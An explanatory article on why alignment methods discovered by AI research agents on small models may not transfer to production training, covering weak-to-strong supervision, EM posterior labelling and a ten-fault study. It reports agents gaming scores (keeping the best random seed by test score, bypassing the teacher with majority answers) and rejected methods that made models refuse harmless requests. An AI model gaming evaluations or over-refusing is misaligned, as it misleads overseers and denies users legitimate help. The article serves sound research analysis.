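# Why results from automated alignment research may fail to transfer to production training

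## What is being transferred, and from where to where?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI models behave as the people who build and use them intend. Much of it is experimental. A researcher picks a fault, such as a chatbot's habit of agreeing with whatever its user believes, trains a model with a change meant to reduce it, and measures whether the fault has become rarer. In 2026, researchers working with the AI company Anthropic had AI agents carry out this whole process. Each agent, called an automated alignment researcher (AAR), is a language model that uses a computer to propose training methods, write and run the code, and analyse the results.

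Automated alignment researchers (AARs) have mostly made their discoveries on small models and proxy tasks, which are short, automatically scored problems. Production training is the long, multi-stage process by which a company prepares a model for public release. A method transfers if the effect measured in the small setting also holds in production training. This matters in practice because, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026), Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, though no part of it fully autonomously.

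The argument for automating alignment research is mostly about speed. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, argues that AI labour may enormously speed up the building of more capable systems, and that safety work will fall behind if it still depends on people, who are slow and few. He also thinks some alignment research is better suited to automation than the rest. People can judge research roughly as they do in ordinary science when experiments give feedback, but they have to judge conceptual research mostly by thinking about it, and they disagree. The easiest tasks to judge are those where the only aim is to increase a number, and the AAR studies of 2026 gave their agents tasks of this kind.

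### One cycle of an automated researcher

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gives the clearest account of the cycle. In that study, AARs worked on ten faults, one at a time, including deception, sycophancy (the flattering agreement described above) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Four agents first read the literature and wrote a shared survey. Then five AARs, each running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the cycle.

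At the start of each cycle, the AAR reads the survey, searches the web and checks a leaderboard of everything the five AARs have tried. It ranks a few candidate methods and writes up the top one as a short paper, before it has any results. The harness then freezes the paper so that the AAR cannot change its reasoning after seeing the score. A monitoring model reads the code and blocks the method if it trains on test questions or copies answers from a stronger model. Next, the AAR trains the target model, an open model with roughly two to seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program loads the trained model, runs the tests and returns a score. The AAR posts the score and code to a forum that the other four read, and records what it tried. It then starts again, and can extend another AAR's code or drop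 the idea. On two of the faults, the AARs began with one family of training methods and switched to another once it scored higher. Over all the runs, they produced 1,601 methods.

Each test score is the fraction of the gap between the model's original performance and a perfect result that the method closes. If the model resists a user's false belief on 60% of test questions before the AAR's training and on 80% after it, the method has closed half the gap to 100% and scores 0.5. Each fault has three to five such tests. The AAR tries to raise the geometric mean of the scores, which falls to zero if even one test shows no improvement. The evaluator disqualifies any method that clearly damages the model's general abilities.

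In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had run a looser version of the loop, with no prescribed steps, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The task was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak teacher model labels training examples for a stronger student model. The labels are often wrong, and the researcher looks for ways to make the student better than its teacher. This mimics people trying to supervise an AI more capable than they are. Methods are scored by the performance gap recovered, or PGR. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the student would get 80% after learning from true labels, a method that brings the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.75, because it closes 15 of the 20 points between them. Nine AARs reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days, while two of the human authors had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning known methods.

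### Why small models and scored tasks

Money and time explain most of the choice. In the April study, each training run took under two hours, and the whole search took about 800 hours of agent work and cost about $18,000. Such short, cheap runs let an agent fail hundreds of times. Training a frontier language model takes tens of thousands of processors, and *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers have to make design decisions at a scale where they can train the model only once.

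An agent that works around the clock also needs an automatic score so that it can evaluate each attempt without waiting for a person. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), an account of the April study for general readers, the team concedes that it deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems are far less neat.

All of this makes the small setting a good place to search, but it gives no reason to think that the small setting resembles the large one. The choice of models makes the two less alike in one respect. Chen and colleagues wanted models with plenty of room to improve, so for each fault they excluded any model that already scored 0.9 or higher on one of the tests. Wen and colleagues likewise picked a teacher and a student with a wide gap between them. A new method may have much less room to improve a production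 model that its company has already trained against the same faults.

### The stages of production training

Production training usually starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across trillions of fragments from web pages, books and code. The pretrained model can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions or decline requests. In supervised fine-tuning, the model then trains on written examples of good answers and learns to produce similar ones.

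In preference training, the model learns from comparisons. People, or another model, look at two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and training makes answers like the preferred one more probable. The datasets can be large. Chen and colleagues cite over 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, which Meta released in 2023, and roughly 300,000 preference pairs for Tülu 3, an openly published training pipeline. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as mathematical problems or programming jobs, a grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Companies repeat, mix and reorder these stages. Preference training also often uses reinforcement learning, so the two stages overlap.

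Alignment methods usually change a part of training that comes after pretraining, most often supervised fine-tuning or preference training. Of the methods that Chen and colleagues' AARs proposed, 98% of those for sycophancy had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for power seeking used preference training. The April methods mainly changed which examples the student saw during fine-tuning, their order, or their labels.

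The change comes at a different point in training, though. In the main August experiments, the AARs worked on models whose makers had already finished training them, so the AAR's half hour came last. In production, such a fix would often come partway through, before reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains survive this later training.

### An effect belongs to a recipe

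König and colleagues give a definition that makes the problem exact. They write the effect of a method as

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here ψ (psi) is the training recipe, which is everything about a training run that its builders control, including the architecture, the data, the order of the stages and the hyperparameters (settings such as how far the model's parameters move at each update). The treatment a is the change under study, such as an extra set of non-sycophantic examples. The outcome y is the measurement taken at the end, such as a test score. y(a) is the outcome of training with the change, and y(∅) is the outcome of the same recipe without it. E is the expected value, an average over the random variation between runs that follow the same recipe, and the vertical bar means "given". The effect τ (tau) is the difference between the expected values of y(a) and y(∅).

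If models that follow some recipe score 62 on average without the extra examples and 70 with them, then τ is 8 points for that recipe on that test. We cannot infer τ for any other recipe from this result, so the claim that "the method works" is incomplete unless it specifies the recipe ψ and the test y.

The effect τ also depends on what "no change" (∅) means. In the August study's main experiments, ∅ is a small open model as publicly released. In production, ∅ is the company's existing recipe, which may already include a lot of training against sycophancy and deception, so τ is only what the new examples add to that. The same examples could add twenty points in one setting and one point in the other, even if both measurements are accurate.

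ψ′ denotes the small recipe and ψ the production recipe. Transfer means that τ(a, y; ψ′) is a good guide to at least the sign and rough size of τ(a, y; ψ). Measuring the production effect directly would take two full production runs, one with the method and one without, and no company will pay for that 1,601 times.

### Three ways for a gain to go missing

Suppose a method gains several points on a proxy task and does nothing useful in production. At least three different things could have happened, and later sections take them apart, because the remedies have little in common. (König and colleagues sort the threats more finely, under four types of validity.)

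The reported gain may never have existed. Suppose an AAR tries 100 methods, none of which has any effect. Every trained model would average 60 over many measurements, but each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of two points. The best of the 100 will then score about 65 by chance. The AAR reports a gain of five points, but τ is zero both on the proxy task and in production. Wen and colleagues found an AAR doing something similar. It trained many models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices, kept the one with the best test score, and used it to train the next generation.

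A gain can also be real but depend on the setting. Suppose a weak-to-strong method replaces the teacher's label with the student's own first guess wherever the two disagree. The teacher has labelled 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no examples correctly, and the student disagrees on 200. If the student is right on 150 of those 200, the method corrects 150 labels and spoils 50, raising the share of correct labels from 70% to 80%. On another subject, where the teacher is just as good but the student is right on only 80 of the 200, the method corrects 80 labels and spoils 120, and the share falls to 66%. Both measurements are sound, because the student's competence is an effect modifier, a feature of the setting that changes the size or sign of the effect. One of the methods that AARs found on chat data in April relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses in this way. It recovered 0.75 of the gap on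 mathematics, but Anthropic reports that it made results worse on code, where those guesses were much weaker.

A score can also rise in both settings without the behaviour people care about improving in either. Imagine a method against sycophancy that raises the share of firm answers on a one-question test from 60% to 80% in a small model, and from 75% to 90% in a production model. The method has transferred well on that test. But suppose the company is mainly concerned about long conversations in which the user pushes back ten times, and both models give in half the time there, with or without the method. Then τ is +20 and +15 points when y is the test score, and zero in both models when y is the behaviour in long conversations. The April study has a real example. On the mathematics problems, one AAR found that the most common answer was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and had the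 strong model choose that answer every time. The researchers disqualified the entry because a high score obtained that way has no bearing on how a weaker supervisor might train a stronger model.

Results can mix these, and a single production measurement may not be enough to separate them. When Wen and colleagues used one of the April methods in training Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. That result alone is about equally consistent with two explanations: the original gain was never real, or it depended on the original models and data.

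## What happened when a method found by AI agents was tried on a production model?

The April 2026 study covers the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 in one paragraph and reports a gain of half a point. How to interpret that gain depends on how the method works. It can overrule a teacher model's label only where the student model assigns a fairly high probability to that label being wrong.

### Weak teachers and strong students

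The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, a problem that came from OpenAI. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked how people could train a system whose work they cannot check, such as a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. They had no such system, so they trained a large model on a small model's labels. They hoped that the large model had already learned most of the task in pretraining, so that even flawed labels would bring the ability out. The risk was that it would learn to copy the small model's mistakes.

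To find out how much ability there was to bring out, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels and called its score the ceiling. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, writes the performance gap recovered (PGR) as

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's score and "student" is the large model's score after training on the teacher's labels. If the teacher scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, the human researchers' PGR of 0.23 would mean a student score of 64.6%, and the agents' 0.97 would mean 79.4%. A student that copies its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

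PGR divides by the gap, so the same change in accuracy produces a larger PGR when the gap is smaller. A half-point change is a PGR of 0.025 when the gap is 20 points and 0.25 when the gap is two points. Wen and colleagues report their small-model results in PGR and the Sonnet 4 result in points, without giving the gap, so readers can't convert one into the other.

Even in 2023, results depended heavily on the data. Burns and colleagues found that GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap on standard language benchmarks. On OpenAI's own data for training ChatGPT's reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Adding a training term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels,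 raised median recovery on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest teacher and strongest student. But no method they tried worked in every setting, and production preference data, the kind used in the Sonnet 4 trial, remained difficult.

### The search on chat data

Wen and colleagues used two open models, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat (half a billion parameters) as the teacher and the pretrained Qwen3-4B-Base (four billion) as the student. They prepared three tasks with two possible answers each: judging which of two chat replies people preferred, whether a solution to a math problem was correct, and whether a program was correct. The agents searched for methods using only the chat task. Some of its test questions came from the training datasets and the rest from two other datasets, so a method that worked only on the training datasets would score lower.

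The human baseline of 0.23 was the best result from four known methods. One trained the student on all the teacher's labels, and another trained it only on the labels the teacher was confident about. A third used the untrained student's own guesses as labels. The fourth used reinforcement learning to train the student to write critiques that would help the teacher judge.

The nine AARs were copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace, a forum shared with the others, and a deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internals or giving some training examples more weight. The different directions mattered a good deal. In a comparison run without them, the agents soon settled on a few ideas, such as self-training (training a model on its own predictions), and Anthropic reports that their final score was almost triple the human score but well short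 of 0.97.

The agents that scored 0.97 had more time and freedom than the people who scored 0.23. The people spent a week tuning four published methods, while the agents had hundreds of hours, could invent methods, and could send predictions to the scoring server without limit. Some of the 0.97 may therefore be a product of the search itself, which a later section covers.

### From chat to mathematics and code

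Wen and colleagues then tried two of the methods on the mathematics and code tasks, with the same two Qwen models. They let themselves retune the hyperparameters but not add or remove any part of a method. Anthropic reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about double the human baseline. The second method, described in the previous section, recovered 0.75 on mathematics and made results worse on code.

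The teacher and student stayed the same and only the task changed, so model size cannot explain why the best method did half as well on code as on chat. Wen and colleagues attribute the second method's failure on code to the student's weak guesses before training, but they offer no similar explanation for the best method.

### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues applied one method found by AI agents to Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training infrastructure and a dataset of comparisons between chat answers, labelled for helpfulness. Their best configuration improved the score on a held-out evaluation by 0.5 points. They describe this gain as within the noise but do not report the size of the noise, the number of runs, or the source of the weak labels. They also tested the method on only one part of production training, so even a clear gain would have shown only that it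 produces better judgements of chat answers on production data, not that a finished assistant behaves better.

Anthropic's two accounts of the trial differ on which method was tested. In the technical report, Wen and colleagues describe it as one of the agents' top-performing ideas and identify it as EM posterior labelling, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. Another method in the same report reached 0.93, and the best result of the search was 0.97. In the news post, Anthropic writes that it tried "the AARs' most effective method". It uses nearly the same phrase for the method that scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, so a reader could easily conclude that this was the method that failed on Sonnet 4. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise says that Anthropic applied "the winning method" to its production model and the effect vanished.

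The technical report is more specific and comes from the people who ran the trial, so it is probably right. If so, the method with the best record on new tasks has no published production result, and the method tried on Sonnet 4, EM posterior labelling, ranked some way below it. Wen and colleagues do not explain the choice. EM posterior labelling has the practical advantage of changing only the training labels, so the finished model runs as usual. The method that scored 0.93 trains 16 copies of the student and averages their predictions, which would take a lot of compute with a production model.

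### How EM posterior labelling works

The method estimates the correct label of each comparison from two imperfect sources, the teacher's label and the student's prediction before any training.

For each pair of answers, the program first asks the untrained student which is better, using several wordings of the question and both orders of the answers. Using both orders helps cancel any tendency to favour whichever answer comes first. Three wordings in two orders give six readings. Each reading is a margin, the log probability the student assigns to A minus the log probability it assigns to B. A margin near zero means the student hardly favours either answer.

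The program then estimates how far to trust the teacher on each comparison. It fits a model of the teacher's errors using the teacher's confidence, the student's average margin, how much the margins varied between readings, and whether the student and teacher agreed. The model gives the probability that the teacher would choose A if A were better and the probability that it would choose A if B were better. Fitting it requires no correct labels, because the program finds the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable.

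Bayes' rule then combines the two sources into a posterior, the probability that A is better given everything observed. The program moves these probabilities closer to 0 or 1 where the evidence is strong and closer to 0.5 where it is weak, then trains the student on them. The trained student should be a better judge than the untrained one, so the program uses the student's new predictions to re-estimate the teacher's errors, recalculates the posteriors, and repeats the training. It does two rounds of this. Alternating between estimating hidden labels and refitting a model to them is called expectation–maximisation, the "EM" in the method's name.

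A simplified case shows where the student's confidence comes in. Suppose the teacher is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is better, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the student's. The teacher chooses A. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A really is better is

P(A | teacher chooses A) = 0.7 × P(A) / [0.7 × P(A) + 0.3 × P(B)]

where P(A) and P(B) are the student's own probabilities. If the student gives B 90%, this comes to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27), or about 0.21. A is now the less likely answer and the label flips to B. If the student gives B only 52%, it comes to 0.336 / (0.336 + 0.156), or about 0.68, and the label stays at A.

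| Student's probability for B | Posterior probability of A | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | A |
| 52% | 0.68 | A |
| 70% | 0.50 | Tie |
| 80% | 0.37 | B |
| 90% | 0.21 | B |

The label flips only when the probability the student gives B exceeds the teacher's reliability, which here is 70%. If the teacher were right 90% of the time, the student would need to give B more than 90%. When the student gives A and B equal probability, the posterior equals the teacher's reliability, so the method keeps the teacher's label. With weak margins throughout the dataset, training on the posteriors is almost the same as training on the teacher's labels, which was one of the baselines.

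In the previous section's example, the student overruled its teacher on 200 of 1,000 labels, which raised the share of correct labels from 70% to 80%. If the student's margins are so weak that it overrules the teacher on only 10 labels and is right on eight of them, the share rises to just 70.6%. A student trained on those labels would be very hard to distinguish from one trained on the original labels.

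The full method estimates the teacher's reliability separately for each comparison, so it can also flip a label when the student's opinion is weaker, if the teacher looks unreliable there. The benefit is limited because the new label can be close to a coin toss. For example, the label flips if the teacher is right 52% of the time on a comparison and the student gives the other answer a 55% probability.

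The method also depends on the student's confidence being accurate. Suppose the student gives B a 90% chance of being better on a group of comparisons where B is better only 60% of the time. The calculation above still gives A a probability of 0.21 and flips the labels. With the true figure of 60%, the posterior for A is 0.61, so the labels should have stayed as they were. Overconfidence therefore does more harm than low confidence, which leaves the teacher's labels unchanged. The second method in the mathematics and code tests may have suffered from overconfidence on code. That method may have been EM posterior labelling, since it too relied on the student's untrained predictions, but Wen and colleagues do not name it.

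### Why the method gained so little

Wen and colleagues examined the student's margins on the production comparisons and report that they were too weak to correct the labels to any useful extent. This is the best available evidence about the trial because it is an observation of the step that failed. Together with the arithmetic above, it is enough to account for a result near zero. However, the method changed the labels too little to show whether better labels would have improved Sonnet 4.

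The reason for the weak margins is less clear. Sonnet 4 is far more capable than Qwen3-4B, and Burns and colleagues found that larger pretrained models are much better at answering questions without any training on them. On that basis, the method should have worked better on Sonnet 4.

Wen and colleagues suspect the problem was how they asked the model to choose. They used a single-token forced choice, in which they showed the model two answers and measured the probability that it would write "A" or "B" next. A pretrained model continues documents, and a single letter gives it no room to reason. They did not try letting the model reason before it chose, or scoring longer continuations instead of one letter.

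An earlier paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), gives this suspicion considerable support. It tested pretrained Llama 3 models on three judging tasks and found that asking directly, even with a carefully optimised prompt, often did no better than guessing. It then tested a method that searches for a set of labels that fit together. The method starts from a few random labels, usually eight, and adds or revises one at a time, favouring sets in which the model can predict each label from all the others and no two labels contradict each other. Without any correct labels, it scored 77.0% on checking mathematical solutions, against 78.1% for training on correct labels, and 90.9% on questions about common misconceptions, against 92.0%. The models already had the ability, but asking directly had failed to bring it out.

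In the same paper, Wen, Ankner and colleagues used a variant of their method with the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4 to label 5,000 pairs of answers for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and trained a reward model on the labels. They then trained one assistant by reinforcement learning with that reward model, and another with a reward model built on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. A production reward model based on Claude Opus 4 scored the two assistants equally on average. The one trained without human labels was ahead on chat and safety and behind on mathematics and code. The pretrained Sonnet 4 therefore contains usable information about which chat answers people prefer, and the weak margins of April 2026 do not show that it lacks this information.

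But crude questioning cannot fully explain the result, because the agents' original method asked its questions in much the same way. On the Qwen models, that method also compared the probabilities of "A" and "B", though over several wordings and both orders, and it recovered 0.78 of the gap. Something else about the new setting must have contributed. Perhaps the public comparisons contained more pairs in which one answer was plainly better, or Qwen3-4B's pretraining had prepared it better for questions in this form. Wen and colleagues changed the model, the data and the training infrastructure together, so their result cannot separate the effects of these changes.

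The production data may also limit what the method can do. Wen, Ankner and colleagues built a test to show where their own method must fail. They invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked a Llama model to judge which of two poems was better without telling it about this preference. The method did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. Some of a company's preferences could be like this, if its raters follow house rules that a pretrained model cannot infer. No way of prompting the model would produce sound margins on those comparisons. The 2025 result makes it unlikely that most of Anthropic's chat preferences are like this, but it does not show what share are, and the April trial may have used different comparisons.

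The trial was also too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. If "within the noise" means less than two standard errors from zero, the standard error was more than 0.25 points, and the data are compatible with a range of true effects at least as wide as zero to one point. With a standard error of one point, the range would run from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.5. The 0.5-point gain was the best result from several configurations, so it probably overstates the true effect slightly.

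The failure of one method is also weak evidence about the others. The method that scored 0.93 examines the student's internal activity for a pattern that separates better answers from worse ones, and gives more weight to training examples where that pattern agrees with the teacher. It does not rely on the untrained student's stated answers, so weak answers to an A-or-B question need not have stopped it, though it could have failed on Sonnet 4 for other reasons. Wen and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the trial that agents' ideas tend to exploit structure in the particular models and data they were found on, and that a method transfers only if the same structure is present again. EM posterior labelling fits that description well, since it exploits a student that is both confident and right where its teacher is wrong. The evidence for the conclusion about agents' ideas in general is this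 trial and the two tests on mathematics and code.

The evidence as a whole makes it more likely that the method barely operated than that it operated and did not help. It leaves open whether a better way of asking the model would have fixed this or the production comparisons are too hard for a pretrained model to judge without further training. A fairly small experiment could help separate these explanations. Anthropic could take production comparisons with trustworthy human labels, let the pretrained Sonnet 4 reason before it chooses, and count how often it is right when it confidently disagrees with the weak teacher. If it is usually right, the method deserves another full trial. If not, at least this way of asking is no better than the first.

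As of early December 2026, neither Anthropic nor any outside group appears to have published such a check or a rerun of the trial. Outside researchers can repeat the work on the Qwen models, because the code and data are public, but the pretrained Sonnet 4 and the production comparisons belong to Anthropic. When Anthropic announced the August study of ten alignment faults, it mentioned the April experiment but reported no second attempt on Sonnet 4. In the closest thing to a follow-up in that study, Chen and colleagues had an agent search directly on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, so whatever it found already worked on a model of production size, without having to transfer from a smaller one.

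## When have methods found by AI agents worked on larger models?

The best evidence that these methods can still work on a different model comes from the August 2026 study of ten alignment faults. Chen and colleagues have since retitled the paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, dropping the word "Reliably". In the abstract, they changed "preserving" general abilities to "largely preserving". The main results have not changed.

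The study includes two kinds of experiment on larger models, and they support different conclusions. In one, the researchers took a method that agents had found on a small model and ran it on a larger one. In the other, agents did the whole search on the larger model.

A transfer test chooses the method a by its measured effect under the small recipe ψ′, then measures τ(a, y; ψ), its effect under the larger recipe ψ. A search on the target chooses a by its measured effect under ψ from the start. Such a search could succeed even if no finding from a small model transferred, so its results are evidence about the agents' ability to search, not about transfer.

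### How the study measures a gain

Chen and colleagues call the share of the gap that a method closes on a benchmark the headroom closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline here is the model's score before the agent's training. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is much more sensitive to the worst benchmark than an ordinary average is. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 10% of the headroom on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 47% but a geometric mean of 34%.

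The best method for reducing sycophancy closed 68% of the headroom on a benchmark about feedback on users' work and 33% on one about personal disputes. Its overall score was 26%, which implies less than 10% on the third benchmark.

The table gives the best score for each fault on the benchmarks the agents were optimising, and the larger model on which the researchers later tested a method.

| Fault | Small model | Headroom closed | Larger model | Size ratio |
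|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of the goal) | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | Qwen3.5-4B | 2.0 |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | Gemma-2-9B | 4.5 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document) | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | Qwen3.5-4B | 2.0 |
| Jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests) | Phi-4-mini | 67% | Olmo-3-7B | 1.8 |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | Phi-4 14B | 2.0 |
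| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 57% | Phi-4 14B | 3.7 |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | Phi-4 14B | 4.7 |
| Hallucination (claims that a given source does not support) | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | Phi-4 14B | 2.0 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | Qwen3.5-4B | 2.0 |

Each of these percentages is the best of many noisy scores (about 150 for a typical fault), so they are somewhat too high.

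### New tests on the same small models

Before trying the methods on a different model, Chen and colleagues tested them on new benchmarks. For each fault, they kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. It had to test the same cause of the fault in different material. For example, a model that lies under pressure has a different problem from one that follows an instruction to lie, so a test of one is a poor check on a fix for the other.

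Some of these unseen benchmarks differed much more than others from the ones the agents had used. The prompt injection benchmark had a new format, testing models that use software tools. The power seeking benchmark used more text-adventure games from a benchmark the agents had already been optimising for. The privacy benchmark was the section of a familiar benchmark on European data-protection law.

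For each of the ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the original model on the unseen benchmark. If the methods had no effect there, all ten results would improve by chance only about once in 1,000 times. The gains are therefore very unlikely to have been all noise or all specific to the benchmarks used in the search.

The second test used Petri, an open-source auditing tool. One AI model invents a scenario and plays the user, and another rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The methods improved on the original models' scores for almost every combination of fault and conversation length.

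Some gains shrank a lot in these audits. Chen and colleagues give exact ratings for two faults in three-turn conversations, where 1 is a perfect score. The average rating for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the way to 1, with a method that had closed 79% of the headroom on its benchmarks. The average for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way, although that method had closed 82% of the headroom. These percentages are only roughly comparable because a judge's ratings and benchmark scores use different scales. Even so, two methods that looked about equally good in the search performed very differently in new conversations with the same small models.

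The methods with the best benchmark scores did not always do best in the audits either. A deception method from the middle of the leaderboard had an average rating of 5.4, about the same as the winner's 5.7. For prompt injection, a middling method reached 2.5 and the winner 2.1. The benchmarks did separate bad methods from decent ones, since the deception method with the lowest positive score left the model less honest than before, with a rating of 8.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of the two faults, and they leave open whether audit results stop improving as benchmark scores rise or the test was too small to detect further improvement.

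Chen and colleagues also reran two of the searches but let the agents train only methods that an AI judge rated as surprising. On sycophancy, the surprising method closed 34% of the headroom, against 23% for the method from the ordinary search, but it did worse in the audits and was barely better than the original model. On power seeking, both methods closed 41%, and the surprising one was far safer in the audits. Each comparison rests on one run, but together they suggest, as the earlier evidence does, that a benchmark score is a weak guide to which of two good methods will work well outside the benchmark.

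### Running the methods on larger models

A method in this study is a complete program that builds its own training data and then trains a model on it. The best one against deception could work on more than one model because it trains each model on that model's own answers. Gemma-2-2B can correctly answer that the capital of Australia is Canberra, then change its answer when the user offers a tip for hearing what they want to hear. To prevent this, the program first asks the model a few hundred ordinary questions and saves the answers. It then adds pressure or misleading text to the questions and trains the model to give its original answers anyway.

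It also builds pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain a true statement or a false one. The model learns to correct the false statement and continue from the true one, so it can't do well by contradicting everything. Other examples teach the model to keep following harmless formatting instructions. The dataset has 2,000 to 2,600 examples.

Nearly everything in this dataset comes from the model being trained or from short lists of facts. When the researchers run the program on Gemma-2-9B, it can collect the larger model's own answers and train on those. Of all the methods the agents proposed, 74% used the target model's outputs in this way. These methods are probably easier to transfer to a larger model than a fixed dataset full of one small model's mistakes, although Chen and colleagues did not test this.

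For each fault, the researchers picked the leading method with the best score on the unseen benchmark and ran it on the larger model. They report that the gain on that benchmark persisted for every fault. In Petri audits of the larger models, where lower ratings are safer, the methods' ratings were no higher than those of the original models.

These results have three limitations. First, the researchers used the unseen benchmark to choose the methods, so it was not a completely fresh test when they used it again on the larger models. The effect is probably small, since they seem to have chosen among only about three candidates per fault, and they did not use Petri to choose. Second, "at or below" could include faults on which the audit rating did not improve. Third, Chen and colleagues present the larger-model results as charts and do not calculate how much of each gain survived, so the results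 are stronger evidence of the effects' direction than of their size.

Third, and in the study's favour, the larger model came from a different developer for four of the ten faults. The biggest increase in size, for power seeking, was from Meta's Llama-3.2-3B to Microsoft's Phi-4 14B. These models differ in data and training as well as size, so at least some of the methods do not depend on the peculiarities of one model family.

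Still, none of the larger models in these tests had more than about 14 billion parameters. All were open models that their makers had already finished training, and the new training came last, as it had on the small models. The tests therefore varied the model within one narrow kind of training setup, and did not include a frontier model or a method applied in the middle of production training.

Training settings tuned for one model can harm another of almost the same size. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, describe an agent that starts from one example of bad behaviour, writes many similar cases, and adjusts the training data and settings until the behaviour is rare. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the agent reduced the failure rate on an outside sycophancy benchmark from 68% to 42%. The team also tested a simpler comparison method, with settings that people had tuned by hand for Qwen. When they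 used those settings on Llama-3.1-8B, its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 46% to 12%.

The agent avoided this collapse by searching again on Llama and choosing new settings. But it had to devote 85% of the training data to ordinary examples to protect the model's abilities, and the sycophancy failure rate fell by only a little over 2%. Zhang and colleagues had therefore found settings that worked well on a 7-billion-parameter model but severely damaged an 8-billion-parameter one, a result that the difference in size doesn't explain. The August methods may have been more robust because 63% of them guarded against forgetting, either by adding a penalty for moving away from the original model or by mixing in ordinary instructions.

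### Searching on the larger model itself

In three further trials, Chen and colleagues had agents search directly on larger models. Two trials used open models, GLM-4-32B (32 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (72 billion). For each model, 12 agents with eight graphics processors each worked for seven days. They tried to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once, and Petri rated every attempt over 548 conversations. The ten kinds differed from those in the main study. They included self-harm, child safety and harassment, but not prompt injection or reward hacking.

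The score was also different. With ten targets, an ordinary geometric mean would drop to zero whenever one of them failed to improve. The researchers instead took the geometric mean over the behaviours that did improve, and multiplied it by the share of the ten that had improved:

score = (number improved / 10) × geometric mean of the headroom closed on those

A method that closes 40% of the headroom on five of the ten behaviours and none on the other five scores 20%, the same as a method that closes 20% on all ten.

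The best acceptable method reached 21.6% on GLM-4-32B and 38.7% on Qwen2.5-72B. The average Petri rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on GLM-4-32B and from 6.54 to 4.30 on Qwen2.5-72B. The improvement varied by category. On GLM-4-32B, the best rating for sexual content was 3.25, down from 5.86, while the best for misinformation was 6.16, down from 7.02. Some rejected methods scored better, mostly by making the model refuse harmless requests.

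These runs show that the agents' way of working is not limited to tiny models, but avoiding the transfer problem this way takes much more compute. Each run had 96 processors for a week, or about 16,000 processor-hours. Training all 1,601 methods in the main study, at half an hour each, would take about 800 processor-hours.

The third trial is the closest to production. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to reduce all ten of the main study's faults at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 could write training data but could not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets. It built the best one, which had about 2,400 examples, from simple templates and public data. Training on that dataset closed 65% of the gap between the early version's audit score and a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's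 full alignment training, had closed 72%.

On this measure, a dataset of 2,400 examples achieved about nine-tenths of what the full process did. Anthropic describes it as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That comparison overstates the small dataset's advantage, because the early version had already had some supervised training on alignment-relevant data, which the 2,400 examples do not include. Production training also has to address many problems besides these ten, so not all of its data was meant to raise this score.

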